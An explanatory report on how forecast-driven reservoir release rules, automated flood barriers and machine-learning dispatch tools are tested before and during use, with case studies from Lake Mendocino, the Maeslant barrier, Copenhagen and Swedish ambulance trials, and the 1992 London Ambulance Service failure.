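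The Corps would not accept a plan that relied on the tolerance alone. The original method allowed the lake to hold up to 111,000 acre-feet in midwinter if the forecast was dry. Jasperse and colleagues report that the operators were not confident in storing that much. In the version tried in the winters of 2019 and 2020, operators could keep the lake above the curve when the forecast was dry, but only up to a fixed limit of 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter. Above that, they had to release water as fast as they safely could, whatever the forecast. The limit meant that a bad forecast, or a badly chosen tolerance, could leave at most 11,650 acre-feet of the flood space filled before a storm.

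Engineers at the Corps also designed a simpler rule that needs no ensemble. It uses one number, the total inflow forecast for the next five days:

- Normally, the lake may stand 11,000 acre-feet above the old curve.
- If the forecast exceeds 15,000 acre-feet, the limit returns to the old curve.
- If the forecast exceeds 20,000, the limit drops to 10,000 below the curve, to make extra room.

The limit goes up again only when the forecast has fallen 3,000 acre-feet below the 15,000 acre-foot trigger. If the forecast rose from 14,000 to 16,000 and then fell to 13,000, the limit would drop to the old curve and stay there until the forecast fell below 12,000. Without this margin, operators might have to reverse course each time the forecast crossed 15,000.

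This rule has no explicit tolerance, but its triggers serve the same purpose, because someone had to decide that operators could keep the extra water at a forecast of 14,900 acre-feet but not at 15,100.

Jasperse and colleagues recommended an ensemble method for Coyote Valley Dam's new manual, but the US Army Corps of Engineers chose the five-day forecast for its draft. According to the Corps' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), the dam's operators could keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water at their discretion and would retain full control of the dam. Officials signed a revised manual in October 2025 (Sonoma Water, *Officials commemorate revised water control manual for Lake Mendocino*, 2025).

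Sonoma Water still runs the ensemble calculation every day and uses it to recommend releases for the Corps to consider. In the earlier trials, operators shared a web page that simulated how a release would affect the lake and the river. They could enter the release that the manual called for, the one from the ensemble method, or one of their own. Only the Corps' San Francisco district could select a release schedule and send it to the forecasters, who needed it to predict flows downstream.

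In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet of water, and a Sonoma Water engineer estimated that it would have held less than 68,000 without forecasts, according to The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026).

### Letting software choose the release

Engineers can have an algorithm search for the tolerance instead of setting it by hand. Taylor and colleagues did this in simulations of 14 Californian reservoirs. Their algorithm adjusts three numbers: how many days have zero tolerance, how fast the tolerance rises after that, and how far the rule curve can rise. It tries many combinations, keeps those that score well and mixes them to produce new ones. In simulations of 2013 to 2023, the resulting rules increased storage by an average of 8.1 percent of capacity.

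People still make the value judgement when they design the score. The researchers heavily penalised any rule that exceeded a reservoir's maximum safe release. With a lighter penalty, the search might have settled on a higher tolerance. The researchers also found that the training data had to include large floods, because otherwise the rules fitted the quieter years too closely.

Another approach is to train a model to choose the release directly, without a tolerance. Li and Jun (2026), in *Reservoir Operation for Flood Control Based on Optimization and Deep Learning Algorithm*, tried this for Namgang Dam in South Korea. They used an optimisation program to find the releases that would have minimised the peak outflow in past floods, then trained a machine-learning model to reproduce those releases from data such as inflow and storage. Such a model is a surrogate, a fast substitute for a slower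 calculation.

A hypothetical flood shows what the optimisation program can achieve with hindsight. Suppose a reservoir has room for 30 more units of water, and the inflow over four hours is 10, 20, 50 and 20 units. An operator who holds everything back will fill the space in two hours and have to let all 50 units through in the third. If the operator knows the inflows in advance, releasing 17.5 units every hour leaves the reservoir just full at the end and reduces the peak outflow from 50 units to 17.5.

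The surrogate has to set the first hour's release before the 50 units have arrived, but Li and Jun report that it successfully reproduced the optimised releases. Past inflow and storage were its most useful inputs, and adding rainfall or forecast inflow didn't improve it. This is surprising, given how much work has gone into using forecasts at Lake Mendocino. Perhaps floods at Namgang tend to develop in similar ways, so the first few hours are a good guide to the rest. If so, the model may do badly in a flood that develops differently. Li and Jun tested it in a simulation of hourly operations and don't report using it to control the dam's gates.

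Surrogates can also replace the hydraulic model that calculates where the water will go, which lets an optimisation program compare many more release schedules before a storm arrives. In *Upstream reservoir operation and downstream floodplain risk*, a review of research on flood models and reservoir control, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues cite findings that deep-learning models can predict flooded areas more accurately than traditional methods but have trouble generalising to new conditions. If the surrogate is wrong about an unusual flood, the program may pick a schedule that works in the surrogate's predictions but not in the actual flood.

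Tran and colleagues also describe an optimisation method for groups of reservoirs that met its storage and flood limits in 93 percent of scenarios, compared with 60 to 70 percent for rule-based operation. This result, too, comes from simulation. The software that has moved real gates is much simpler. The program at Ross River Dam, for example, looks up the lake level in a table.

### The Maeslant barrier

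The Maeslant barrier, near Rotterdam, can close the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between the port and the North Sea. Its two huge floating gates swing out from the banks and then sink to the bottom.

The trade outlet Dutch Water Sector describes the closure as fully automated. A computer predicts the sea level from wind speed, wind direction and the tide. If it predicts a level of 3 metres, it starts the closing procedure without a person having to approve it. In the terms used for dams and ambulances, the decision becomes binding when the predicted level reaches 3 metres, before the sea has risen that far.

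People make the important choice in advance, when they set the threshold. A lower threshold would give more protection against forecasts that are slightly too low, but it would also close the port to ships more often, so the Dutch water authority, Rijkswaterstaat, keeps closures to a minimum. For storm Eleanor in January 2018, it lowered the threshold to 2.6 metres to test the barrier in stormy conditions. The barrier closed because of this change, for only the second time in a real storm, and the rest of the procedure could stay the same.

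Large barriers can also be operated manually. Rijkswaterstaat closes the Eastern Scheldt barrier, a four-kilometre row of 62 steel gates, this way when it expects the sea to rise above 3 metres. Storm Eleanor led to the 27th closure of that barrier and the 180th closure of the Thames Barrier in London.

Storm closures at Maeslant are so rare that staff get little practice at them, which is an argument for having a computer close the barrier. But their rarity also means there is little evidence of how well the computer works, so Rijkswaterstaat has to rely heavily on software checks and yearly trial closures. The barrier's next storm closure came in December 2023.

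The water balance also shows how fast a river fills the space behind a closed barrier. If a river brings 2,000 cubic metres a second into a closed-off area of 100 square kilometres (round numbers, not Rotterdam's), the water rises by about 7 centimetres an hour, or 70 centimetres in ten hours. If the barrier closes too early or stays shut too long, the river can flood the land behind it. The operators therefore need a forecast of the river as well as the sea.

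### Where the chain breaks

A release or closure can go wrong even when the software works as designed, most obviously because the forecast is biased. Jasperse and colleagues compared reconstructed ensemble forecasts for 1985 to 2010 with the winter inflows that followed. For the first six days ahead, the actual inflow was near the top of the ensemble's range far too often, so the forecasts tended to be too low. They were more reliable when they predicted very large inflows, which is when the release decision matters most.

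A bias like this makes the real risk higher than the tolerance. If every inflow in the ten-member example should have been 20 percent larger, two members instead of one would exceed the threshold after a release of 7. An operator who had accepted a 10 percent risk would unknowingly be running a 20 percent risk.

Individual forecasts can also be far off. Jasperse and colleagues estimate that the worst rainfall forecast error in their sample of large events, in January 2008, would have made the five-day inflow forecast about 9,700 acre-feet too low. That is most of the 11,000 acre-feet that the five-day rule lets operators keep above the old curve. Errors this large were rare. In February 2019, forecasters failed to predict that an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air from the Pacific, would stall over the area. Operators at Lake Mendocino had less warning than usual but still managed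 the lake safely.

Taylor and colleagues show a forecast for Oroville, a much larger Californian reservoir, from 1 February 2017. It correctly predicted that inflow would rise over the next two weeks, but even the ensemble underestimated the peak. They conclude that the reservoir would have needed empty flood space as well as a risk tolerance. This supports the Corps' decision to limit how much extra water its operators may keep.

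The right limit will vary from place to place. Wilson and colleagues, writing on short-term reservoir operations, point out that forecasters predict California's atmospheric rivers better than thunderstorms in the Midwest. They also warn that forecast errors can leave operators worse off than if they had ignored the forecast. For example, an operator might empty part of a reservoir for a storm that never comes, just before a drought.

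A faulty gauge causes a different problem, because it affects every member of the ensemble in the same way. Suppose the level gauge in the example is stuck at 80 when storage is really 85. The software would still recommend a release of 7, when it should recommend 12. The forecasts would be no more spread out than usual, so they would give no sign of the error. An error in the river model's starting conditions, such as how wet the ground is, would be hidden in the same way. Jasperse and colleagues explain that the forecasts all start from the same conditions and differ only in the weather.

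A table that sets gate openings by lake level doesn't need a forecast, but it relies even more on the gauge. If the gauge stuck during a flood, gates in automatic mode could stay where they were while the lake rose, unless a second gauge showed the error or a person noticed it.

Even with a perfect forecast, the dam may not be able to release the water in time. If the outlets in the example can pass only 2 units a day, operators can release at most 6 units in three days. Two members then still exceed the threshold, so the operators can't meet the 10 percent tolerance.

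At Lake Mendocino, a steady release of 2,000 cubic feet a second would take about three days to remove 11,650 acre-feet, and longer if water was flowing in. Operators would have to start at least three days before they needed the space, and earlier still because they must change the flow gradually to protect fish. With larger outlets, and a river that could carry more, they could wait for a more accurate forecast.

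The river downstream often sets the tightest limit on releases. Operators at Lake Mendocino try to keep the flow at Hopland below 8,000 cubic feet a second, where flooding starts. The river has exceeded that level in 70 of the past 80 years. Much of the water at Hopland comes from streams that join the river below the dam, which operators can't control. When the river is near flood level, water takes about six hours to get from just below the dam to Hopland.

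Suppose operators release 3,000 cubic feet a second because they expect the other streams to bring 4,000. If heavy rain raises the streams to 6,000, the total at Hopland will be 9,000. Operators can close the gates as soon as they notice, but the water they released over the previous six hours will still be on its way. To avoid this, they need an accurate forecast of rain below the dam as well as above it.

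The timing is harder to judge further downstream. At the same flow, water takes about a day and a half to reach Guerneville, a town that floods in about half of all years. Water released on a dry day could arrive with the next day's storm water. Operators have limited influence over floods there, because Lake Mendocino and a second reservoir together collect water from only 15 percent of the land that drains to the town. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their early simulations covered only the upper part of the river, and that the ensemble method might increase the risk of flooding further downstream.

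When several dams share a river, uncoordinated releases can make flooding worse even if each reservoir stays within its own design limits. Tran and colleagues cite cases of this collected by the International Commission on Large Dams. Near the coast, high tides and local rain can add to the flooding. Tran and colleagues found that studies of optimising releases rarely account for either, so a schedule that looks best in such a study could still send water into a coastal city at high tide.

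## Testing dispatch tools before they influence live calls

A dispatch service can test a new tool in four stages. It can run the tool on old calls, then on live calls with the output hidden, then show staff the output in a random half of cases, and finally keep measuring once everybody uses it. A tool that does well at one stage may still do poorly at the next. In Copenhagen, a program that recognised cardiac arrests in old recordings was just as accurate on live calls, but it was not clear that dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised more arrests than those who didn't.

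### Old calls and hidden output

In retrospective validation, researchers run the software on past calls whose outcomes they know and count how often it was right. Most of the evidence on dispatch software comes from these tests, including the results from Singapore and Nanning. The tests put no patient at risk, and there can be enough records to measure rare errors.

Replaying past calls is a fair test only if the software gets exactly what staff knew at that point in the call. A note typed after the crew arrived would make the predictions look far better than they are. The records also have gaps, since a caller who never got an ambulance may have no outcome on file. A replay also can't show how a dispatcher would have reacted to the output.

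Silent running means operating the system on live data while hiding its output from staff. It shows whether the data arrive in time, whether the computers can handle a busy night, and how many alerts staff would have to deal with, but not how staff would respond.

A recent pilot in Scotland had the main safeguard of silent running, which is that call handlers see none of the tool's output. According to the Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*, the service arranged to send copies of its emergency call recordings to Corti, a Danish company, for four months from April 2025. Corti had already trained its model on more than 10 million emergency calls from elsewhere, and the Scottish recordings were meant to teach it local dialects and phrases. Call handlers worked as usual, and callers could opt out by email. But the pilot was closer to training than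 to silent running, because the model learned from recordings and didn't process calls as they came in.

The Scottish Ambulance Service's *FOI 24-512 AI Usage* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, says that the service was testing audio software outside the live system, under a non-disclosure agreement with an industry partner. A later reply from the service, *FOI 25-384 AI Usage in SAS* (2025), adds that staff consulted the UK's data protection regulator and completed its 32-item risk toolkit before the pilot began. They also completed a data protection assessment. These checks address privacy and data risk and can't establish whether the software recognises sick patients.

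Progress was slow and not very public. *Delivering our 2030 Strategy Update* (Brogan, 2026), a March 2026 paper for the Scottish Ambulance Service's board, describes a project to audit call recordings with artificial intelligence. Managers had "refocused" the project after reviewing its aims and timetable. The May paper of the same title (Scottish Ambulance Service, 2026) reports that data transfers ended in September 2025 and that, after some early difficulty, staff had matched enough data to train a model. The service and its supplier then wrote an evaluation together and sent it to senior managers in March 2026. In May they were still agreeing the next steps with the clinical team.

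Neither board paper names the supplier, but the dates fit the Corti pilot. Auditing old recordings is a more modest use than helping a call handler during a call, so the service may have lowered its ambitions, although neither paper states this. The project summaries give no accuracy figures, and since the supplier helped write the evaluation, outsiders would need to see those figures before relying on the evaluation.

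The control groups of the Copenhagen and Swedish trials are better examples of silent running in the strict sense. In both, the software processed live cases and stored its output without showing it to anyone.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service employs nurses and paramedics as dispatchers and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. From September 2018 to December 2019, software analyzed the calls, recalculated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest, and flagged the call when that probability passed a threshold. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* identifies the platform as Corti's and describes a later project to adapt it for Wales.

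In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned the flagged calls to two groups. In the alert group, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. In the control group, the software recorded the time of the alert without showing it to the dispatcher.

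| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Received during the trial | 226,130 |
| Processed by the software | 169,049 |
| Flagged as suspected cardiac arrest | 5,847 |
| Randomly assigned | 5,242 |
| Analysed | 654 |

A quarter of the calls never went through the software because the servers were too small and kept going down. Before assignment, the researchers excluded 605 flagged calls in which the alert came only after the dispatcher had put the caller on hold to consult a doctor. After assignment, they excluded another 4,588, of which 4,283 were false alarms with no cardiac arrest recorded in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. In most of the rest, the caller was a police officer or had already called about the same patient, another service had forwarded the call, an ambulance crew had witnessed the cardiac arrest, or somebody had already started resuscitation.

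Dropping 87.5 percent of the calls after randomisation probably did little harm to the comparison. Whether a patient's heart has stopped doesn't depend on what the dispatcher sees on a screen, so the two groups should still be alike. But the exclusions mean the trial measured only how often dispatchers recognised a real arrest that the software had also recognised.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) in the alert group and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A rough 95 percent interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or none. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in 64.8 percent of calls with alerts and 61.9 percent without, a difference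 that could also be due to chance.

The software itself performed well, and its accuracy on live calls almost exactly matched the earlier retrospective study. It recognised 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, up from 84.1 percent in that study, and correctly left 97.4 percent of other calls unflagged, up from 97.3 percent. Across all the calls it processed, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did.

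It also raised many more false alarms, because cardiac arrests are rare. The table applies the trial's rates to 10,000 calls, of which about 66 would be arrests.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 56 | 51 |
| False alarms | 258 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 18% | 56% |

A dispatcher who saw an alert therefore knew, or soon learned, that alerts were wrong about four times in five, so it was reasonable to hesitate. Dispatchers in the alert group recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Those in the control group recognised it 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared. The software flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, but dispatchers who saw the alerts were only about two seconds faster than those who didn't.

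Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and, in hindsight, should have had more training. In 22 calls, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. Another possible reason is that the same dispatchers worked on calls in both groups. If the alerts taught them what to listen for, they may have improved on the control calls too.

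Dispatchers also had little room to improve. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which required 712 calls. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests counted in the trial, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. The trial was big enough to detect an improvement close to that maximum, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

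Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent. The gap between the software's 85.0 percent and the dispatchers' 77.5 percent would by itself come to about 83 arrests. On these figures, a service would send between 18 and 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. That might well be worth it for a cardiac arrest, if the ambulances are available.

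Hiding output also raises an ethical concern, and it is defensible only while it's uncertain whether the alerts help. In the control group, dispatchers did not see the alerts and never recognised 32 real arrests that the software had flagged. If they had missed arrests at the same rate as in the alert group, they would still have missed about 23 of the 32.

### The Swedish trial

Spangler and colleagues had a more encouraging result with their score for ranking patients waiting for an ambulance. Their trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, and the second of the two regions joined in June 2024. When a dispatcher pressed the button to compare patients during an ambulance shortage, a server randomly assigned that shortage to one of two groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw a mark beside the patient with the highest score, while in the other, the software calculated and stored the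 scores without showing them.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, based on the vital signs the crew measured on arrival. Ties also counted as correct, which helps explain why choosing at random would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. This measure had two advantages. The crews didn't know which group a patient was in, and the developers had not trained the software to predict these scores directly.

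| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages analysed | 660 | 585 |
| Sickest patient went first | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |
| Median total wait of the patient sent first | 29 minutes | 32 minutes |

The odds of a correct decision were about 2.15 to 1 with the tool (68.3/31.7) and 1.67 to 1 without it (62.5/37.5), a ratio of about 1.29. The published odds ratio, which accounts for missing data, is 1.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63 (a substantial benefit).

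The tool led to one more correct decision in about every 17 shortages. This nearly doubled dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points, even though they departed from the recommendation in about a fifth of cases. The trial did not measure whether patients lived longer or recovered better.

A second analysis, in the first region only, used the outcomes that the model predicts, such as treatment by the crew and admission to hospital. It gave a similar odds ratio of 1.31. A third analysis compared how much sicker the first patient was than the others. The average gap in early warning scores was 1.08 points with the tool and 0.62 without, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

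#### How firm the result is

The researchers planned to include 1,500 shortages but stopped the trial at 1,245 because they needed the results for a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but it did make the trial less able to detect a real difference. Even the full target looks low. The researchers expected the tool to raise correct decisions from 65.3 to 70.3 percent, and by the standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase requires about 1,370 shortages in each group. When a small trial only just reaches significance, the true effect is often smaller than the estimate.

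The two groups were also uneven. Before exclusions, 969 shortages had gone to the tool and 876 to the control group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 3 percent of the time. Dispatchers could see which group a shortage was in, and some may have pressed the button again hoping to get the mark. The researchers had expected this, so the server assigned repeated comparisons of the same patients to the same group, but dispatchers could get around this by adding another patient to the list.

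The researchers excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance left before the dispatcher compared the same patients again. Of these, 200 had started in the control group, which fits the suspicion that dispatchers repeated comparisons to change the assignment. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and average early warning score, so the imbalance probably didn't create the result, but it's hard to be sure when dispatchers can influence the assignment.

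Missing vital signs are a more serious weakness. Crews did not record 11 to 14 percent of the readings, depending on the type, sometimes because the patient had gone to hospital some other way. Hospital records filled some of these gaps, leaving 3.7 to 4.8 percent missing. The researchers estimated the rest by multiple imputation, in which software predicts each missing value from the patient's other data, with some random variation. They did this ten times and combined the results.

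The random variation depends on a starting number, the seed. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can move the main result from statistically significant to not significant, so it should carry little weight that the published p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The estimate of a modest benefit is still the best available, and it is close to what the earlier simulations predicted.

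The result covers priority 2 adults in two regions where nurses answer the calls. Spangler and colleagues excluded priority 1 patients for safety, along with callers whom the nurses had referred to other care. They suggest the tool might help more where call-takers have less medical training, but nobody has tested that. Dispatchers also chose when to use the tool. During the trial, 12,650 eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes, which usually means a shortage, but the comparisons included only 4,207 patients.

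The shorter time from comparison to dispatch also calls for caution. The researchers had not planned to analyse dispatch times and did so only after staff pointed out that speed mattered. Researchers who look at many outcomes afterwards will usually find some that differ by chance. A median of 96 seconds instead of 202 would be welcome, and it is plausible because a dispatcher with a recommendation may have less to discuss, so the difference is worth testing in the next trial.

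#### Keeping the model up to date

A model can become less accurate as the conditions in which it is used change, which is called drift. Nurses may start writing their notes differently, or a new illness may change the mix of callers. During the trial, a monitoring committee checked how closely the risk scores followed patients' early warning scores, without looking at which group each patient was in.

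The committee thought it saw a decline early in the trial, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again in June 2024, when the second region joined, without changing its design either time. They found no steady loss of accuracy between updates. Because the trial tested a model that people monitored and updated, a service that installed the software and left it alone could not count on the same results.

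### Monitored use

Once every dispatcher uses a tool, the service can no longer compare cases with and without it. It can still watch for drift, system failures and complaints, but the tool now affects the records used to judge it. If a high score brings an ambulance sooner, some patients will arrive at hospital in better condition, and their scores will seem too high. A service could avoid this by hiding the output from dispatchers in a small random share of cases, if it could justify doing so.

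Monitoring also has to measure performance separately for different groups of callers. Suppose software recognises 88 percent of cardiac arrests when the caller speaks fluently and 60 percent when the caller has a strong accent. If a tenth of callers have strong accents, the overall figure is still 85 percent, about the same as in Copenhagen.

Seattle's fire department began using artificial intelligence on live medical calls in 2023. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), it did so without first addressing a 2019 memo's warning that such software could introduce bias based on accent, disability or race. Experts have called on the department to suspend the software until after a public evaluation.

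The software, made by Corti, prompts dispatchers to route some callers to a nurse-staffed call centre in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away, according to a Seattle Times story carried by the trade outlet FireRescue1. The Copenhagen trial offers little support for this use, because a false alarm there sent an ambulance to somebody who didn't need one, while a mistaken prompt in Seattle could delay an ambulance for somebody who does.

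### What the London failure adds

A model can pass all of these tests and still be part of a system that fails. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched from writing calls on paper forms and assigning ambulances manually to a new computer system for taking calls, tracking vehicles and choosing which ambulance to send. The system used no machine learning. Don Page, Paul Williams and Dennis Boyd led the official inquiry into its failure and reported in February 1993.

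The service moved all of London to the new system on 26 October, with 81 known faults outstanding. By the next afternoon, it had gone back to a partly manual method. The inquiry found that the computers had largely worked as designed on those two days and had not failed technically, but the design could not cope with real conditions.

The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but it didn't get this because radio coverage had gaps and crews sometimes pressed the status buttons late or in the wrong order. If a choice depends on five vehicles' records, each record is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77 percent of the time.

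The errors then compounded. Working from wrong locations, the software sent the wrong ambulance, or two to the same patient. It produced a warning for each case it couldn't resolve, and the warnings piled up faster than staff could clear them, which slowed the system down. Patients waited longer and rang again. Those repeat calls added to the load, and staff didn't always recognise them as duplicates. A test on old calls would have missed this, because old records don't include the repeat calls that the new software's delays would cause.

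Staff were not ready either. Some had trained long before the launch and had forgotten much of it, and the service had rearranged the control room, so people were working in unfamiliar places beside unfamiliar colleagues. Many had little confidence in the system. The old method had relied on their knowledge of London, and the new layout made it harder for them to step in to correct poor allocations by the software.

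The fallback failed a week later, early on 4 November. The system slowed down and then stopped, and staff went back to paper. A programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent and never released it, and after about three weeks there was none left. A standby server should have taken over, but the developers had designed that switch for the fully computerised version. The service was by then using a mixture of computer and printed forms, and nobody had tested what would happen if the server failed in that arrangement.

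Dispatch tools can still run short of capacity, even though software is now easier to test under load and the cloud has made extra capacity cheap. In a carefully run trial in Copenhagen, 26 years after the London failure, undersized servers left a quarter of calls unprocessed. This did little harm because dispatchers could do their jobs without the alerts, whereas London's ambulances depended on the system.

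### Clinical safety standards in the UK

England has two standards meant to catch problems of this kind before health software goes into use. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that installs and uses the software, such as an ambulance trust. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The process described here comes from the 2018 editions. NHS England has since been reviewing both standards, so the details may change.

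Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing this kind of risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient, how likely and how severe each would be, and what the organisation has done about it. The organisation then writes a clinical safety case, which gives the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must finish this work before the software goes live and revisit it when the software changes. Retraining a model, as the Swedish researchers did twice, would count as a change.

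A single hazard can require work from both the manufacturer and the ambulance trust. Suppose a cardiac arrest alert stops working because its server is overloaded, and a dispatcher takes the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart is beating. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer might test the server at several times the normal number of calls and add a clear warning to the screen when the software is offline. Under DCB0160, the trust might train dispatchers never to interpret a missing alert that way, and rehearse a shift without the software. The manufacturer can't do the trust's part, because it doesn't control the trust's staff or fallback procedures.

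Researchers in Wales took the same approach to cardiac arrest software. Sujan (2022) planned to ask people in and around the Welsh Ambulance Service how safe they thought such a tool would be, and then to build a clinical safety case for it. The plan is based on an estimate that call centre staff miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

The standards do not set a minimum accuracy or require a randomised trial. A manufacturer could satisfy DCB0129 with retrospective results and a thorough hazard log. The software might still make no difference to patients, as may have happened in Copenhagen. No outside body has to approve the safety case, and the clinical safety officer who signs it usually works for the organisation that wants to sell or use the software. The protection this process gives therefore depends a good deal on whether that officer can delay a launch when managers want to go ahead.

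## Testing release rules, software and gates before a flood

A dam may go decades without the kind of flood its release rule is meant for, so engineers collect evidence in stages. They test a new rule on past winters and artificial floods, then run it alongside the existing rule during a real winter. If the results are good, they ask for temporary permission to use it, and only later rewrite the water control manual. At Lake Mendocino this process took from 2014 to 2025. The software and machinery that carry out a rule need separate tests, because even a good rule won't work if the gates fail to open.

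### Replaying past winters

A hindcast runs a forecast or operating rule on past events, using only the information available at the time. For Lake Mendocino, the National Weather Service reconstructed ensemble forecasts for January 1985 to September 2017. Engineers then simulated the dam and river under the old rule curve and four alternatives. The first was a pure ensemble method with no rule curve. The second was a hybrid that added a cap on extra storage, and the third was a modified hybrid that let the lake start refilling on 15 February. The fourth was the Corps' five-day rule.

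Jasperse and colleagues compared the results on 16 measures, from flood peaks to the number of days when high water would block the road to a campground. The table gives two of them. Storage on 10 May shows how much water is available for the dry months.

| Rule | Median storage on 10 May | Expected flood damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old curve | – | $15.23 million |
| Pure ensemble | +27% | $15.13 million |
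| Hybrid | +15% | $14.94 million |
| Modified hybrid | +20% | $14.92 million |
| Five-day rule | +18% | $15.20 million |

All four alternatives saved water without raising total flood damage. But the choice of rule doesn't affect the total much, because about three-quarters of the damage occurs at Guerneville, where the dam has little influence. The total can also hide small local losses. At Cloverdale, which is closer to the dam, expected annual damage rose by about 2 percent under the pure ensemble method, from $703,000 to $719,000. That method would also have cut hydropower by 13 percent.

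The engineers tested the five-day rule less realistically than the others. The rule relies on a single inflow forecast, and they had no archive of those forecasts going back to 1985, so they substituted either the average of the reconstructed ensemble or a value near its upper end. The errors in these substitutes may differ from those in the forecasts operators receive.

### Floods larger than any on record

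Thirty-three years is a short time in which to look for extreme floods. If a flood has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year, the probability of seeing at least one in 33 years is

1 − 0.995^33 ≈ 0.15.

Even a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any given year would appear in only about 28 percent of such records. According to CW3E's *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, Lake Mendocino had only one major flood from 1985 to 2010, in February 1986, and a flood of that size is expected about once every 25 years. A rule could do well in all those winters and still fail in a much larger flood.

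The usual remedy is to enlarge real storms. In the earlier simulations, forecasters took the three largest storms in the record and increased the heaviest five days of rain until the inflow matched the estimate for a 200-year or 500-year flood. Jasperse and colleagues scaled four storms to both sizes, producing eight artificial floods, each with a matching ensemble forecast.

These floods are a harder test than the historical record, but each enlarged storm keeps the timing of the original. Its forecast is adapted from the one for the original, smaller storm, and forecasters might misjudge a real 500-year storm by much more. Nobody has measured a 500-year flood at Lake Mendocino, so its size is estimated from a much shorter record.

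The engineers also worried about storms in quick succession, particularly after February 2019. The *Lake Mendocino Full Viability Assessment* (2020), by the engineering company HDR, describes a further test based on 18 days in December 2005 and January 2006, when one large storm followed another. The table shows how each rule changed the peak uncontrolled spill in a 200-year flood. Uncontrolled spill is water that runs over the spillway whatever the operator does.

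| Rule | Four enlarged storms | Back-to-back storms |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ensemble | −60% | +22% |
| Hybrid | −78% | −68% |
| Modified hybrid | −79% | −68% |
| Five-day rule | −59% | +3% |

In the second test, the spill was worse under the pure ensemble method than under the old curve, and the five-day rule lost its advantage, probably because the lake had not emptied enough after the first storm. The effect downstream was small. Compared with the old curve, peak flow at Hopland was 2 percent higher under the pure ensemble method and almost unchanged under the five-day rule. In the 500-year version, the lake spilled 7 percent less under the pure ensemble method than under the old curve.

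Jasperse and colleagues call these results "fully consistent" with the earlier ones, which is fair for the river but somewhat overstates the agreement for the spillway. The results matter because the Corps based its draft manual on the five-day forecast. The 2020 simulations closely approximate the new rule but don't test it exactly, because the draft allows slightly more extra water than the simulated five-day rule did and lets operators use their discretion, whereas the simulations applied each rule mechanically.

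Rapid sequences of storms also caused unsafe releases in simulations by Taylor and colleagues, who used an algorithm to fit release rules for 14 Californian reservoirs. When they fitted the rules to all ten years of data, no reservoir exceeded its maximum safe release. They then left out one year at a time, fitted the rules to the other nine and tested them on the missing year. In these tests, three reservoirs exceeded the safe release on a total of 20 days: twelve at Pine Flat and seven at Pardee in 2017, and one at Exchequer in 2023. Pardee exceeded its limit when the rule had to make room for a second flood less than two weeks after the first.

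To remedy the problem, the researchers lowered the storage limit at reservoirs where the training years had included smaller floods than the period from 1994 to 2013. No reservoir then exceeded its safe release, and average storage fell by only 4 percent. The lower limits still can't protect against a flood larger than any since 1994. At Oroville, the largest inflow in the study was one that occurs on average about once every 33 years.

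A dry test period also makes keeping more water look safer than it is. Taylor and colleagues found that most of the extra storage came from raising the limit during a decade with few large floods, and much less from using forecasts. The forecasts were still valuable, because reservoirs had to release water at the maximum safe rate more often when the researchers raised the limit without them.

The shortage of floods affects machine-learning forecasts too. *Machine learning and optimization applied to the assessment of flood hazard magnification* (Zarei, Bozorg-Haddad and Loáiciga, 2026) simulated the 2019 floods at two dams in south-western Iran. The model predicted monthly inflow less accurately in the months when floods are most common. Its early forecasts for 2019 were mostly too low, so the simulated operators kept too much water.

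Even so, by the researchers' measure, the system's vulnerability to flood damage was 65 percent worse under the real operators than in the replay, and 92 percent worse than in a second replay with perfect knowledge of the inflow. The second replay is a useful addition to any hindcast because it shows how much damage even a perfect forecast could not have prevented.

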